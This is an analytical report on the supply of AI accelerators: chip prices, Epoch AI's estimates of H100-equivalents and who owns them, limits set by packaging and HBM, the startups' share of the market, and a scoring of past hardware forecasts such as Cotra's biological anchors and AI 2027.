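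Production costs can also rise. If the price of HBM doubled, a B200 would cost about $9,300 to make. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that memory accounts for $2 million of the $7.8 million cost of a rack of Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. The GPUs cost about $55,000 each, 57% more than in the comparable Blackwell rack. A Rubin GPU would have to be 57% faster to match its predecessor's performance per dollar, before counting the extra cost of memory.

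### Whether startups have lowered prices

There is little sign so far that startups have forced Nvidia to charge less. About ten years after the first wave of startups entered the market, Nvidia could still price the B200 at roughly five times its production cost. The H100's price fell by about a fifth after inflation between 2023 and 2025, but that could be due to the easing of the severe 2023 shortage, Nvidia's release of a better chip, or competition from AMD, Google and Amazon, which were supplying far more computing than any startup.

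Startups may have had effects that can't be seen in published prices. A large customer can use a rival's offer to negotiate a private discount, and Nvidia might have charged even more without the threat of new competitors. Its deal with Groq suggests it took at least one of them seriously. But the deal also let Nvidia decide how much of its own Groq-based hardware to sell and at what price, which may have weakened price competition.

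Epoch AI's series leaves out Groq and Cerebras because its sales database does not track them, so the trend would not reflect cheaper inference on their machines. The omission probably matters little for the average because startups have sold so few chips. FuriosaAI's first delivery of RNGD was 4,000 units, while Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025.

Competition has had a more visible effect on the price of using AI models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on several benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate the causes, they looked at models that anyone can download. Many companies sell access to the same downloadable model, so they cannot charge much more than it costs to run. Prices fell somewhat faster for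 models that only their developers sell, and they attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they estimate that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of about three a year.

This evidence is about companies that sell the output of models, so it cannot show how chip startups affected Nvidia's prices. The difference between 30% and 49% growth in performance per dollar is a factor of about 1.15 a year, which is small compared with the threefold gain from algorithms. In forecasting what a given AI task will cost, an error in the hardware trend may therefore matter less than an error about algorithms. The hardware trend matters much more in forecasting how many operations a fixed budget will buy.

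While chips are scarce, small startups also have no reason to charge much less than Nvidia, because they can sell everything they make at close to Nvidia's price. Many startups need the same HBM, packaging and foundry capacity as Nvidia, so their chips may partly replace GPUs instead of adding to the total supply. Groq and Cerebras depend less on HBM, but they have competed mainly on speed per user, not on price.

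## How much AI compute exists and what limits the supply of more

By the start of 2026, chip designers had sold accelerators with more computing capacity than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At full load, those chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. A data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use power.

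The unit in these estimates is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for memory or networking, so it is a better guide to training capacity than to how fast the chips can generate text.

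### Counting chips from revenue

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales database starts with quarterly revenue from data-centre computing, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its estimated price.

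Estimates of how many chips Nvidia has sold depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and its successor, the H200. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. (His slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because he counts each of the two dies in a package as a GPU.) For comparison, Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

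The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, in January 2026 the group fixed a programming error that had made its prices too high. The fix pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back to almost what it was before. The Blackwell comparison is a better test, and the model's estimate there was 15% too low. The model may assign too much of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, assume too high a price for Blackwell, or assume too many of the more expensive B300s.

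Estimating AMD's AI chip sales takes one more guess because the company reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors. AMD said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that they made up 40–53% of AMD's data-centre revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or $1.7–2.4 billion. At $12,500 per MI300X, each billion dollars of revenue corresponds to 80,000 chips.

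Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates their number from what Google pays Broadcom, the company that turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom processors, mostly for Google, which puts Google's share at roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each chip by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts. A TPU v7 costs Broadcom around $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it.

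That method is sensitive to when Google switches from one TPU to the next. The v6e has almost five times the peak speed of the v5e but costs only about 1.5 times as much, so the same spending buys three times as much computing capacity. In January 2026, Epoch AI moved some of these transitions earlier and revised Broadcom's margins, which raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their computing capacity by 36%.

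Epoch AI now bases its Amazon figure on the company's February 2026 statement that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". It had previously estimated about 2.5 million, partly from satellite images of two large data centres and assumptions about what share of the chips those centres held. A Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so the correction removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the January world total.

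Huawei publishes no usable figure for its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates to get a total of about 800,000 for 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had earlier obtained processor dies from TSMC and memory from abroad. The difference is about 4% of what the world bought that year.

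Epoch AI has since added a sixth designer, Cambricon, so the database now includes one company from the 2016 wave of startups, though a publicly listed one. Cambricon's annual report lists total sales of 117,436 units in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,204 small edge chips and counts each of the remaining 110,232 units as 0.26 of an H100, for a total of about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

The table combines these methods with figures for the last quarter of 2025 from a chart by the data-graphics site Voronoi, which uses the same unit. The chart's totals for Amazon and Huawei match Epoch AI's revised estimates. Cambricon isn't in the chart and would add well under 1%.

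| Designer | Main evidence | H100-equivalents shipped, fourth quarter 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue divided by estimated prices | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | Payments to Broadcom divided by a price built up from production cost | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | Estimated revenue divided by estimated prices | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | The company's stated total, spread over time | 221,000 | 4.9% |
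| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for a single chip type in a single quarter run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Independent errors partly cancel in the total, but a mistake about Nvidia's prices affects everything. The total counts chips when they are delivered, which may be weeks or months before they are used, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Old chips are a small part of the total, though, because the market is growing so fast.

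### The total and its growth

In its later methodology, Epoch AI estimates that more than 10 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025 and about 20 million cumulatively. The cumulative figure probably includes early 2026, since designers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025 and the total in January was about 15 million.

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its October 2026 update reports on the capacity that designers add each quarter, rather than total capacity. These additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

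The two rates are compatible because the first describes all the chips in the world and the second only the new ones. The stock can grow faster than 2.5-fold a year for a while because sales are large compared with the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while new capacity rose 2.7-fold. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually settle at the same rate. Extending the older figure for three years gives a 36-fold increase, compared with 16-fold for the newer one.

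Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant. It could be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July. Sales in the latest quarters are also an uncertain guide to supply because Nvidia can hold finished chips for some time. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for China once exports were approved. Sales counts exclude these chips, which equal 5% of everything sold up to then.

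### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, because of its TPUs.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates relies on Nvidia's repeated statements that about half its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies. Epoch AI uses analysts' reports to divide that half among them, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. It gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. It raised Meta's figure from 11% because the lower estimate would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending fell in a year when Meta was building AI data centres as fast as it could.

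OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 11% of the world total. With computing this concentrated, a handful of purchasing decisions determine whether a new company's chip ever becomes a visible part of the supply.

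### Wafers, packaging and memory

Most data-centre accelerators need processor dies, advanced packaging and HBM, so the number of them the industry can build is the smallest of three quantities:

*chips = the least of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (packaging wafers × chips per packaging wafer) and (HBM ÷ HBM per chip)*

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each input Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used. TSMC makes most of the leading-edge wafers and packages the chips using CoWoS, which places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

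| Input | Supply in late 2025 | Outlook for 2026 | Used by the four designers in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers on 3–5 nm processes | About 1.1 million a quarter | AI's share to rise as Nvidia's Rubin moves to 3 nm | About 11% |
| Advanced packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month | 90,000–110,000 a month by December | 80–85% |
| HBM | $11.2 billion a quarter | Effectively sold out, with the shortage expected to last through 2027 | Nearly all |

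The component supply figures are all indirect estimates from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. For wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm, then adds about a tenth for other foundries. SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafer output for the four quarters of 2025 were 4–12% lower than Epoch AI's. For packaging, Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end figures. For HBM, it divides one supplier's revenue by that supplier's estimated market share.

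A rough calculation compares the three limits in the last quarter of 2025. Suppose every AI chip had been a B300, which has two processor dies and 288 GB of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, $11.2 billion of HBM would have been enough for 2.6 million chips. Packaging capacity was about 200,000 wafers in the quarter. If each held 15 chips of this size, TSMC could have packaged 3 million. If each 5 nm wafer yielded 30 good dies, the 640,000 wafers available would have supplied 9.6 million chips, assuming none were used for phones and computers.

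By this estimate, HBM is the limit, but only narrowly. At an HBM price of $12 per gigabyte, there would have been enough memory for 3.2 million chips, and packaging would have been the limit instead. Only the conclusion about wafers holds under all plausible assumptions.

The limit on supply has moved from packaging to memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, while new chips such as the B300 and the TPU v7 needed far more memory than their predecessors. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% by the end of 2025. Buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to go in them.

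Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 also show a reserve of $3.8 billion in raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that the part meant for data-centre GPUs is mostly HBM. If so, Nvidia was holding up to 25% of the HBM that the whole industry produced in three months.

The expected growth in packaging can be used to check forecasts for 2026. If capacity expands steadily and reaches the middle of each estimated range, TSMC could package about 1.02 million wafers in 2026, 58% more than the 645,000 in 2025. For sales of computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold, each packaging wafer would also have to carry about 58% more computing capacity. This is possible when a new generation of chips arrives. In 2025 the HBM market roughly doubled in value while new computing capacity rose 2.7-fold. A forecast based on the past growth rate therefore depends on Rubin arriving on time and in volume.

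New capacity also takes time to increase chip sales. Epoch AI assumes that the foundry finishes a processor die about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Packaging lines that open in December 2026 will therefore add to supply in 2027.

Small chip companies can still get started despite the HBM shortage. If the four large designers left 5% of the HBM in the last quarter of 2025, that 5% was worth $560 million and was enough for about 130,000 chips with as much memory as a B300. FuriosaAI's first delivery, by comparison, was 4,000 cards. The shortage would become a serious obstacle only when such a company tried to grow to a few percent of the market and would then be bidding against Nvidia for the same stacks.

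### Whether chips without HBM add to supply

A startup that uses HBM takes stacks that Nvidia or Google would otherwise have bought, so total computing grows only if the startup's chip does more with each gigabyte than theirs would. Groq and Cerebras more plausibly add to the total, because their SRAM-based chips need neither HBM nor the packaging step that attaches it. They do need wafers, but AI designers use only about a ninth of the most advanced ones. Groq's first chip was made on a 14 nm process, so it did not use the most advanced wafers.

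The usual reply is that SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. At 4 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB, which requires at least 12 of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors. The model also fits in the 576 GB of HBM on two B300s, whose four processor dies take up less than a seventh of a wafer, assuming a wafer yields 30 dies. By this measure, Cerebras uses about 90 times as much advanced silicon to store one copy of the model.

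Storing a copy is a harsh test, because a copy on 12 wafers can answer each user much faster and has far more arithmetic units. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether wafers would run out. At the 2024 price of $2–3 million per system, Cerebras would run out of customers long before it ran out of wafers. One percent of the world's 5 nm output in late 2025 was about 25,600 wafers a year. If Cerebras could turn all of them into working systems and sell them at that price, it would take in $51–77 billion a year, many times the value of its contract with OpenAI.

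The extra silicon mainly raises costs, which limits these machines to customers who will pay for speed. Within that market, they add to supply for now. They will add less as Rubin and other new accelerators move to 3 nm, where Apple and other phone and computer makers already compete for wafers, and they could reduce it if HBM makers catch up with demand after 2027.

### How much the startups sell

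Epoch AI believes the chip designers missing from its database together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of that would be chips that large companies make for themselves, such as Microsoft's Maia. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, though most were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications about equal to an H100's, but it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in the middle of that year and probably sold far fewer.

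Revenue puts a tighter limit on the startups' share of the market. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) put companies' expected 2025 spending on AI processors and accelerator cards at $220 billion. Groq told investors that it expected $500 million in revenue that year, about 0.2% of that spending. Some of Groq's revenue was for cloud services rather than chips, so this percentage overstates its share of hardware sales.

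The sum below is deliberately generous. It assumes that Cerebras and SambaNova each sold as much as Groq expected to, and that the four Chinese companies that listed in 2025 and 2026 tripled their 2024 revenue.

| Company | Assumed revenue in 2025 | Share of $220 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Groq (its own expectation) | $0.5 billion | 0.2% |
| Cerebras (assumed equal to Groq) | $0.5 billion | 0.2% |
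| SambaNova (assumed equal to Groq) | $0.5 billion | 0.2% |
| Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame (three times 2024) | $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Total | $2.4 billion | 1.1% |

Doubling Cerebras's figure would raise the total to 1.3%. Adding Cambricon, which sold about $940 million of data-centre chips, would bring the original total to 1.5%. The total also leaves out dozens of smaller companies, but most of them had little or nothing to sell. Denglin, for example, sold only about $25 million of processors in the first four months of 2026.

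The startups' share of computing capacity is probably lower than their share of revenue. Cambricon charged about $8,500 for a chip worth 0.26 of an H100, or nearly $33,000 per H100-equivalent, while an H100 cost around $25,000. Cerebras and Groq charge for speed per user, which the H100-equivalent does not measure. One percent is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for startups' share of the capacity added in 2025.

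### Large contracts and buyers' own chips

Cerebras's agreement with OpenAI, worth more than $10 billion, is the best evidence that a startup could outgrow this limit. If OpenAI spends the money evenly over three years, Cerebras will receive about $3.3 billion a year. That is about 0.8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was running at $430 billion a year in the quarter to October 2026. The contract also covers running the machines, so the percentage for hardware alone is smaller.

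Anthropic's TPU orders are an example of buying from a supplier that is already large. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic committed in 2025 to more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 to buy and 600,000 to rent from Google. If all of them are v7s, they equal 2.3 million H100s, or 15% of the world's total AI compute at the start of 2026. At the price Google pays Broadcom, a million v7s cost about $12 billion, not much more than OpenAI agreed to pay Cerebras.

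Tom's Hardware reports that a second agreement will give Anthropic another 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, 3.5 gigawatts would support about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, and newer chips should do more computation per watt.

Google can also change its output quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, double the capacity shipped the quarter before. That increase of 1 million H100-equivalents was probably several times what all the startups sold in a year. An unexpected jump in supply therefore seems more likely to come from the chips that Google, Amazon and other large buyers design for themselves than from new companies. OpenAI's Jalapeño may become another of these chips.

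### Chinese suppliers

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Startups matter more in this smaller market. If China received about 10% of the capacity sold in 2025, or a million H100-equivalents, Cambricon supplied about 3% of China's capacity and 0.3% of the world's. The company is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI cites. Even if none were faster than its current model, they would amount to 130,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times its 2025 sales.

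A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may keep Cambricon from reaching its target of 500,000 chips. Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM until the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December, just before American export controls took effect. Cambricon's current chip has 80 GB of HBM, so 500,000 chips would require 40 million gigabytes from stockpiles, Chinese producers or smugglers. A new Chinese chip design that didn't need HBM could therefore increase China's supply by much more than the same design would increase supply in the United States.

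### When turnover changes the total

The effect of any company's rise or fall on world supply depends on how much capacity it involves and on how much of that capacity would otherwise not exist:

*change in supply = capacity affected × share that nobody else would have supplied*

The table compares four events, assuming that 25 million H100-equivalents are sold in a typical year, which is 2025's 10 million after one year of 2.5-fold growth. It also assumes that the startups supply 1% of these, or 250,000. The last two columns show how long the market would take to grow by the same amount as each change, first at 2.5-fold a year and then at 40% a year, which is how fast it might grow if memory or money is short.

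| Event | Change in yearly supply | Growth time at 2.5-fold a year | Growth time at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups lose half their sales and nobody replaces them | −125,000 (−0.5%) | 2 days | 5 days |
| A buyer with 11% of the market moves half its orders to a new chip that uses HBM no better than a GPU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same buyer moves half its orders to chips without HBM, and others buy the GPUs it gives up | +1.4 million (+5.5%) | 3 weeks | 2 months |
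| Nvidia adds chips without HBM equal to 20% of its GPU output | +3.3 million (+13%) | 7 weeks | 4 months |

A shakeout among today's startups would resemble the first event. Dozens of companies could fail, and the effect on the world supply of AI compute would still be smaller than the error in any estimate of that supply. Someone forecasting total supply can therefore ignore a shakeout.

The second and third events differ only in the memory the new chip uses. OpenAI was about as large as this buyer at the end of 2025. To match the third event, a buyer that size would have to spend roughly $24 billion a year on the new chips, based on Nvidia's current revenue. OpenAI's payments to Cerebras are perhaps a seventh of that, so they fall somewhere between the first row and the third.

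The last event requires an established company to mass-produce a startup's design, and Nvidia has begun to do this with Groq's. Nvidia has the customers and the money to reach 20%, but it has published no sales figures for the new racks. While HBM is scarce, if a customer buys these racks instead of GPUs, Nvidia can sell the GPUs to someone else, so total supply still rises. Once HBM is plentiful, the racks would replace GPUs, and the gain in supply would shrink towards zero.

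Even the largest change in the table equals only seven weeks of growth at the recent rate. A change of that size would matter more if growth slowed, which is also when buyers would be most interested in designs that avoid the scarce parts. All four rows use H100-equivalents, but a chip built around SRAM generates text faster than its peak arithmetic speed implies, so the gains in the last two rows could be larger for inference alone.

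### Why governments need the counts

A government that wants to monitor the largest AI training runs or enforce a limit on them has to know how many chips exist before it can tell whether it has found them all. Public estimates aren't precise enough for that. Epoch AI's count of Blackwell chips differed from Nvidia's own statement by about 460,000 chips, which have more than half the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese ownership also exclude smuggled chips.

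Factory records would be far more accurate than estimates based on revenue. One foundry does almost all the advanced packaging and three companies make the HBM, so inspectors could account for nearly every large accelerator by visiting four suppliers. This count would miss chips without HBM, which are too few to matter much today. But if Nvidia or a large buyer adopts them on the scale shown in the last two rows of the table, inspectors would also have to track processor wafers, most of which go into phones and computers.

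## Past hardware forecasts checked against what happened

Several forecasts published since 2018 made predictions about AI hardware for 2024 or 2025, so there are now results to compare them with. One simple score works for all of them:

*score = actual value ÷ predicted value*

A score of 3 means the outcome was three times the forecast, and a score of 0.5 means it was half. A larger error is more acceptable in a forecast made years ahead than in one made a few months ahead.

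### Market size and Nvidia's revenue

In December 2018, the consulting firm McKinsey forecast that sales of AI-related chips would reach about $67 billion in 2025. TechInsights later estimated that spending on AI processors and accelerator cards would reach $220 billion that year, about 3.3 times McKinsey's figure. The forecast was too low by even more than that, because McKinsey's total also included memory, storage and networking chips. McKinsey expected growth of about 18% a year, whereas $220 billion implies about 37%.

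AMD sells accelerators and benefits if investors expect a large market, but its early estimates were also too low. In June 2023 its chief executive, Lisa Su, estimated that the accelerator market would grow from $30 billion that year to more than $150 billion in 2027. Six months later she raised the estimates to $45 billion for 2023 and more than $400 billion for 2027. In October 2024 she forecast $500 billion for 2028, and in November 2025 AMD forecast $1 trillion for 2030, for a broader market that included other data-centre chips.

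Assuming steady growth, AMD's June 2023 estimate implied sales of about $67 billion in 2025, and its December estimate implied $134 billion. The 2025 figure of $220 billion is 3.3 times the first and 1.6 times the second. AMD's first estimate was off by as much after about two years as McKinsey's was after seven. Part of AMD's error was in the size of the market at the time, since Su later raised her figure for 2023 by half. In October 2026 Nvidia's data-centre revenue was running at $430 billion a year, or roughly $350 billion without networking, more than twice what AMD had first expected the whole market to be in 2027.

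Stock analysts underestimated Nvidia's revenue over a much shorter period. In May 2023 they expected total revenue of about $7.2 billion for the quarter to July. Nvidia forecast $11 billion, and the result was $13.5 billion, which gives the analysts' forecast a score of 1.9. Annual figures collected by Epoch AI show how quickly Nvidia's data-centre business grew.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Data-centre revenue | Part from computing | Growth in data-centre revenue |
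|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | |
| To January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 3.2-fold |
| To January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 2.4-fold |
| First nine months of the next year | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | |

Nvidia's computing revenue rose ninefold in two years. At the start, most of it came from the A100, which cost about $10,000 to $15,000. By 2024 most came from the H100 and H200, at around $28,000. The average price per chip roughly doubled, and Nvidia sold about four times as many chips. Price per operation fell because an H100 does about three times as many 16-bit operations a second as an A100. An analyst who knew the new chip's specifications could still have missed how many customers would buy it at twice the old price.

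### What startups expected of themselves

Startups' own projections were too high. Groq first told investors to expect more than $2 billion of revenue in 2025, then cut the figure to $500 million by July of that year. Its final result is not public, but if it met the lower target, its revenue was less than a quarter of the original projection. Customers did want fast text generation, so Groq seems to have misjudged how much it could deliver that year.

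In March 2022 Graphcore announced that by 2024 it would build a computer called Good, after the mathematician Jack Good. It would perform more than 10 billion billion operations a second and cost up to about $120 million. The computer had not appeared when SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024, so the plan counts as a miss. Graphcore's revenue in 2022 was $2.7 million, about 2% of the price of the largest version.

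Graphcore did not share in the AI chip boom, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the boom in 2022 but assumed every supplier would benefit would have been badly wrong about the company.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. To estimate how much computation the training would take, she used comparisons with brains and evolution, which gave the report its nickname, "biological anchors". She then forecast how much computation a dollar would buy and how much a developer would spend.

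Cotra expected one dollar to buy about 0.4 quintillion operations in 2025 (a quintillion is a billion billion), and the price to halve every 2.5 years after that. In August 2022, she raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 quintillion in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. That is nearly ten times as many operations per dollar, an increase that would take about eight years at the rate she first forecast.

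*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra's reasons for correcting her 2020 figure. Cotra had based it on renting a V100 for about $1 an hour, but large companies paid a third to half as much. The A100, which came out around the same time as her report, delivered two to three times as much per dollar. She had also assumed that developers would use a third of a chip's peak speed, and by 2022 they were using perhaps half. Multiplied together, the three corrections give a factor of between 6 and 14. Two of the three came from discounts and how well developers used their hardware, rather than from a better chip.

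The actual figure for 2025 depends on which costs one includes. An H100 in a server cost about $35,000. Running for three years at a third of its peak 16-bit speed, it would perform about 0.9 quintillion operations per dollar, excluding electricity. A B200 running for five years at half its peak would perform about 4.9 quintillion per dollar, counting only the price of the chip. Cotra's original forecast therefore scores between 2 and 12, and the revision between 0.2 and 1.3. She was right that her first number was too low, but the revision may have been too high.

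The rate of progress she forecast has held up much better. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, which means 32% more computing per dollar each year. That matches Epoch AI's long-run trend, though not the faster growth since 2023. So her main error was in the starting level. Cotra had warned that these numbers were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all those she used, and that she had not interviewed any hardware experts about them.

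But she overestimated spending. She expected the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion by 2025. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in 2023, cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, and the cost of the largest runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2025 would cost about $550 million counting from 2022, or $230 million counting from 2023, for a score of 0.2 to 0.6.

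The two errors partly cancelled out, so both parts of her forecast would look accurate to anyone who checked only the total. A billion dollars at her original price would have bought 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates for the largest runs of 2025, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4, are around 5 × 10²⁶.

Later forecasters with newer data did worse on spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, less than GPT-4 had already cost. The growth trend puts the actual figure at about $100 million to $230 million, or 3 to 7 times the forecast. Some participants thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and one wrote that the days of easy money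 might be over.

They also predicted that the price of computing would fall more slowly, halving every 4.1 years. Hadshar quotes a participant who complained that five of one team's eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that omitted Nvidia's newest data-centre chips.

The biological anchors model's largest error was in algorithmic progress, not hardware or spending. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the model, and a 2023 extension by the researcher Tom Davidson, with later measurements. The two models predicted that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0 a year instead of the predicted 1.3. These figures imply that physical computation in training runs grew 3.6-fold a year instead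 of about 2.8-fold, partly because training runs got longer, which the models did not account for. Over five years, the algorithm error compounds to a factor of about 65, and the error in physical computation to less than 4.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives a similar comparison for Davidson's model alone, in which actual growth was about 12-fold a year, against an expected 2.5-fold. The numbers vary with the version of the model and the data, but in both comparisons actual growth was three to five times the expected annual rate.

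### AI 2027 and Epoch AI's projection for 2030

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Its accompanying hardware forecast, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), gives figures for each year to 2027. Dean expected the world to produce 11 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and to have 18 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million at the start of 2026, with more than 10 million of them sold in 2025. These counts are at least 0.8 times Dean's forecast for the total and 0.9 times his forecast for production.

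These scores hide two larger errors, a starting estimate that was too high and a growth rate that was too low. Romeo Dean estimated that the world had 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and assumed the total would grow 2.1-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that the total tripled that year, which implies a starting figure of about 5 million. Some of the gap between the starting figures may come from definitions, since Epoch AI leaves out several smaller chip designers.

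The figures for OpenAI show the same pattern. Romeo Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, which gives about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI at 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. The score for 2025 is 1.1, although OpenAI started with less than Dean estimated and grew faster than he expected, by 4.4-fold.

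His assumption about price was also close. He expected the five largest American buyers to spend $20,000 to $23,000 on servers per H100-equivalent in 2025. Epoch AI's data imply that buyers spent about $19,600 on the chips alone, and the rest of the server would bring the total into his range or slightly above it.

His 2025 forecast of 15 gigawatts for all AI data centres was too low. Epoch AI's chip count implies at least 20 gigawatts once servers and cooling are included, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts capacity at the start of 2026 at about 30 gigawatts. These estimates are 1.3 to 2 times his forecast. He assumed about 830 watts per H100-equivalent across all the chips in use, while OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents works out at about 1,100 watts each.

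Romeo Dean correctly expected packaging and HBM to limit production, and he thought a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028. Packaging and HBM were both much scarcer than wafers in 2025. But he was too optimistic about how fast packaging would expand. He expected raw packaging capacity to double each year, and TSMC's is on course to rise by about 58% in 2026.

His figure for the end of 2026 is 40 million H100-equivalents. If the 15 million at the start of the year grows 2.6-fold, the most recent annual rate, the total will be 39 million.

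The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run, while quantitative progress overall was at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Giving equal weight to each of the 15 predictions, seven of which were about compute, raises the average to 75%. Hardware was therefore one of the more accurate parts of the scenario, though it is easier to predict less than a year ahead, when factory plans are already public.

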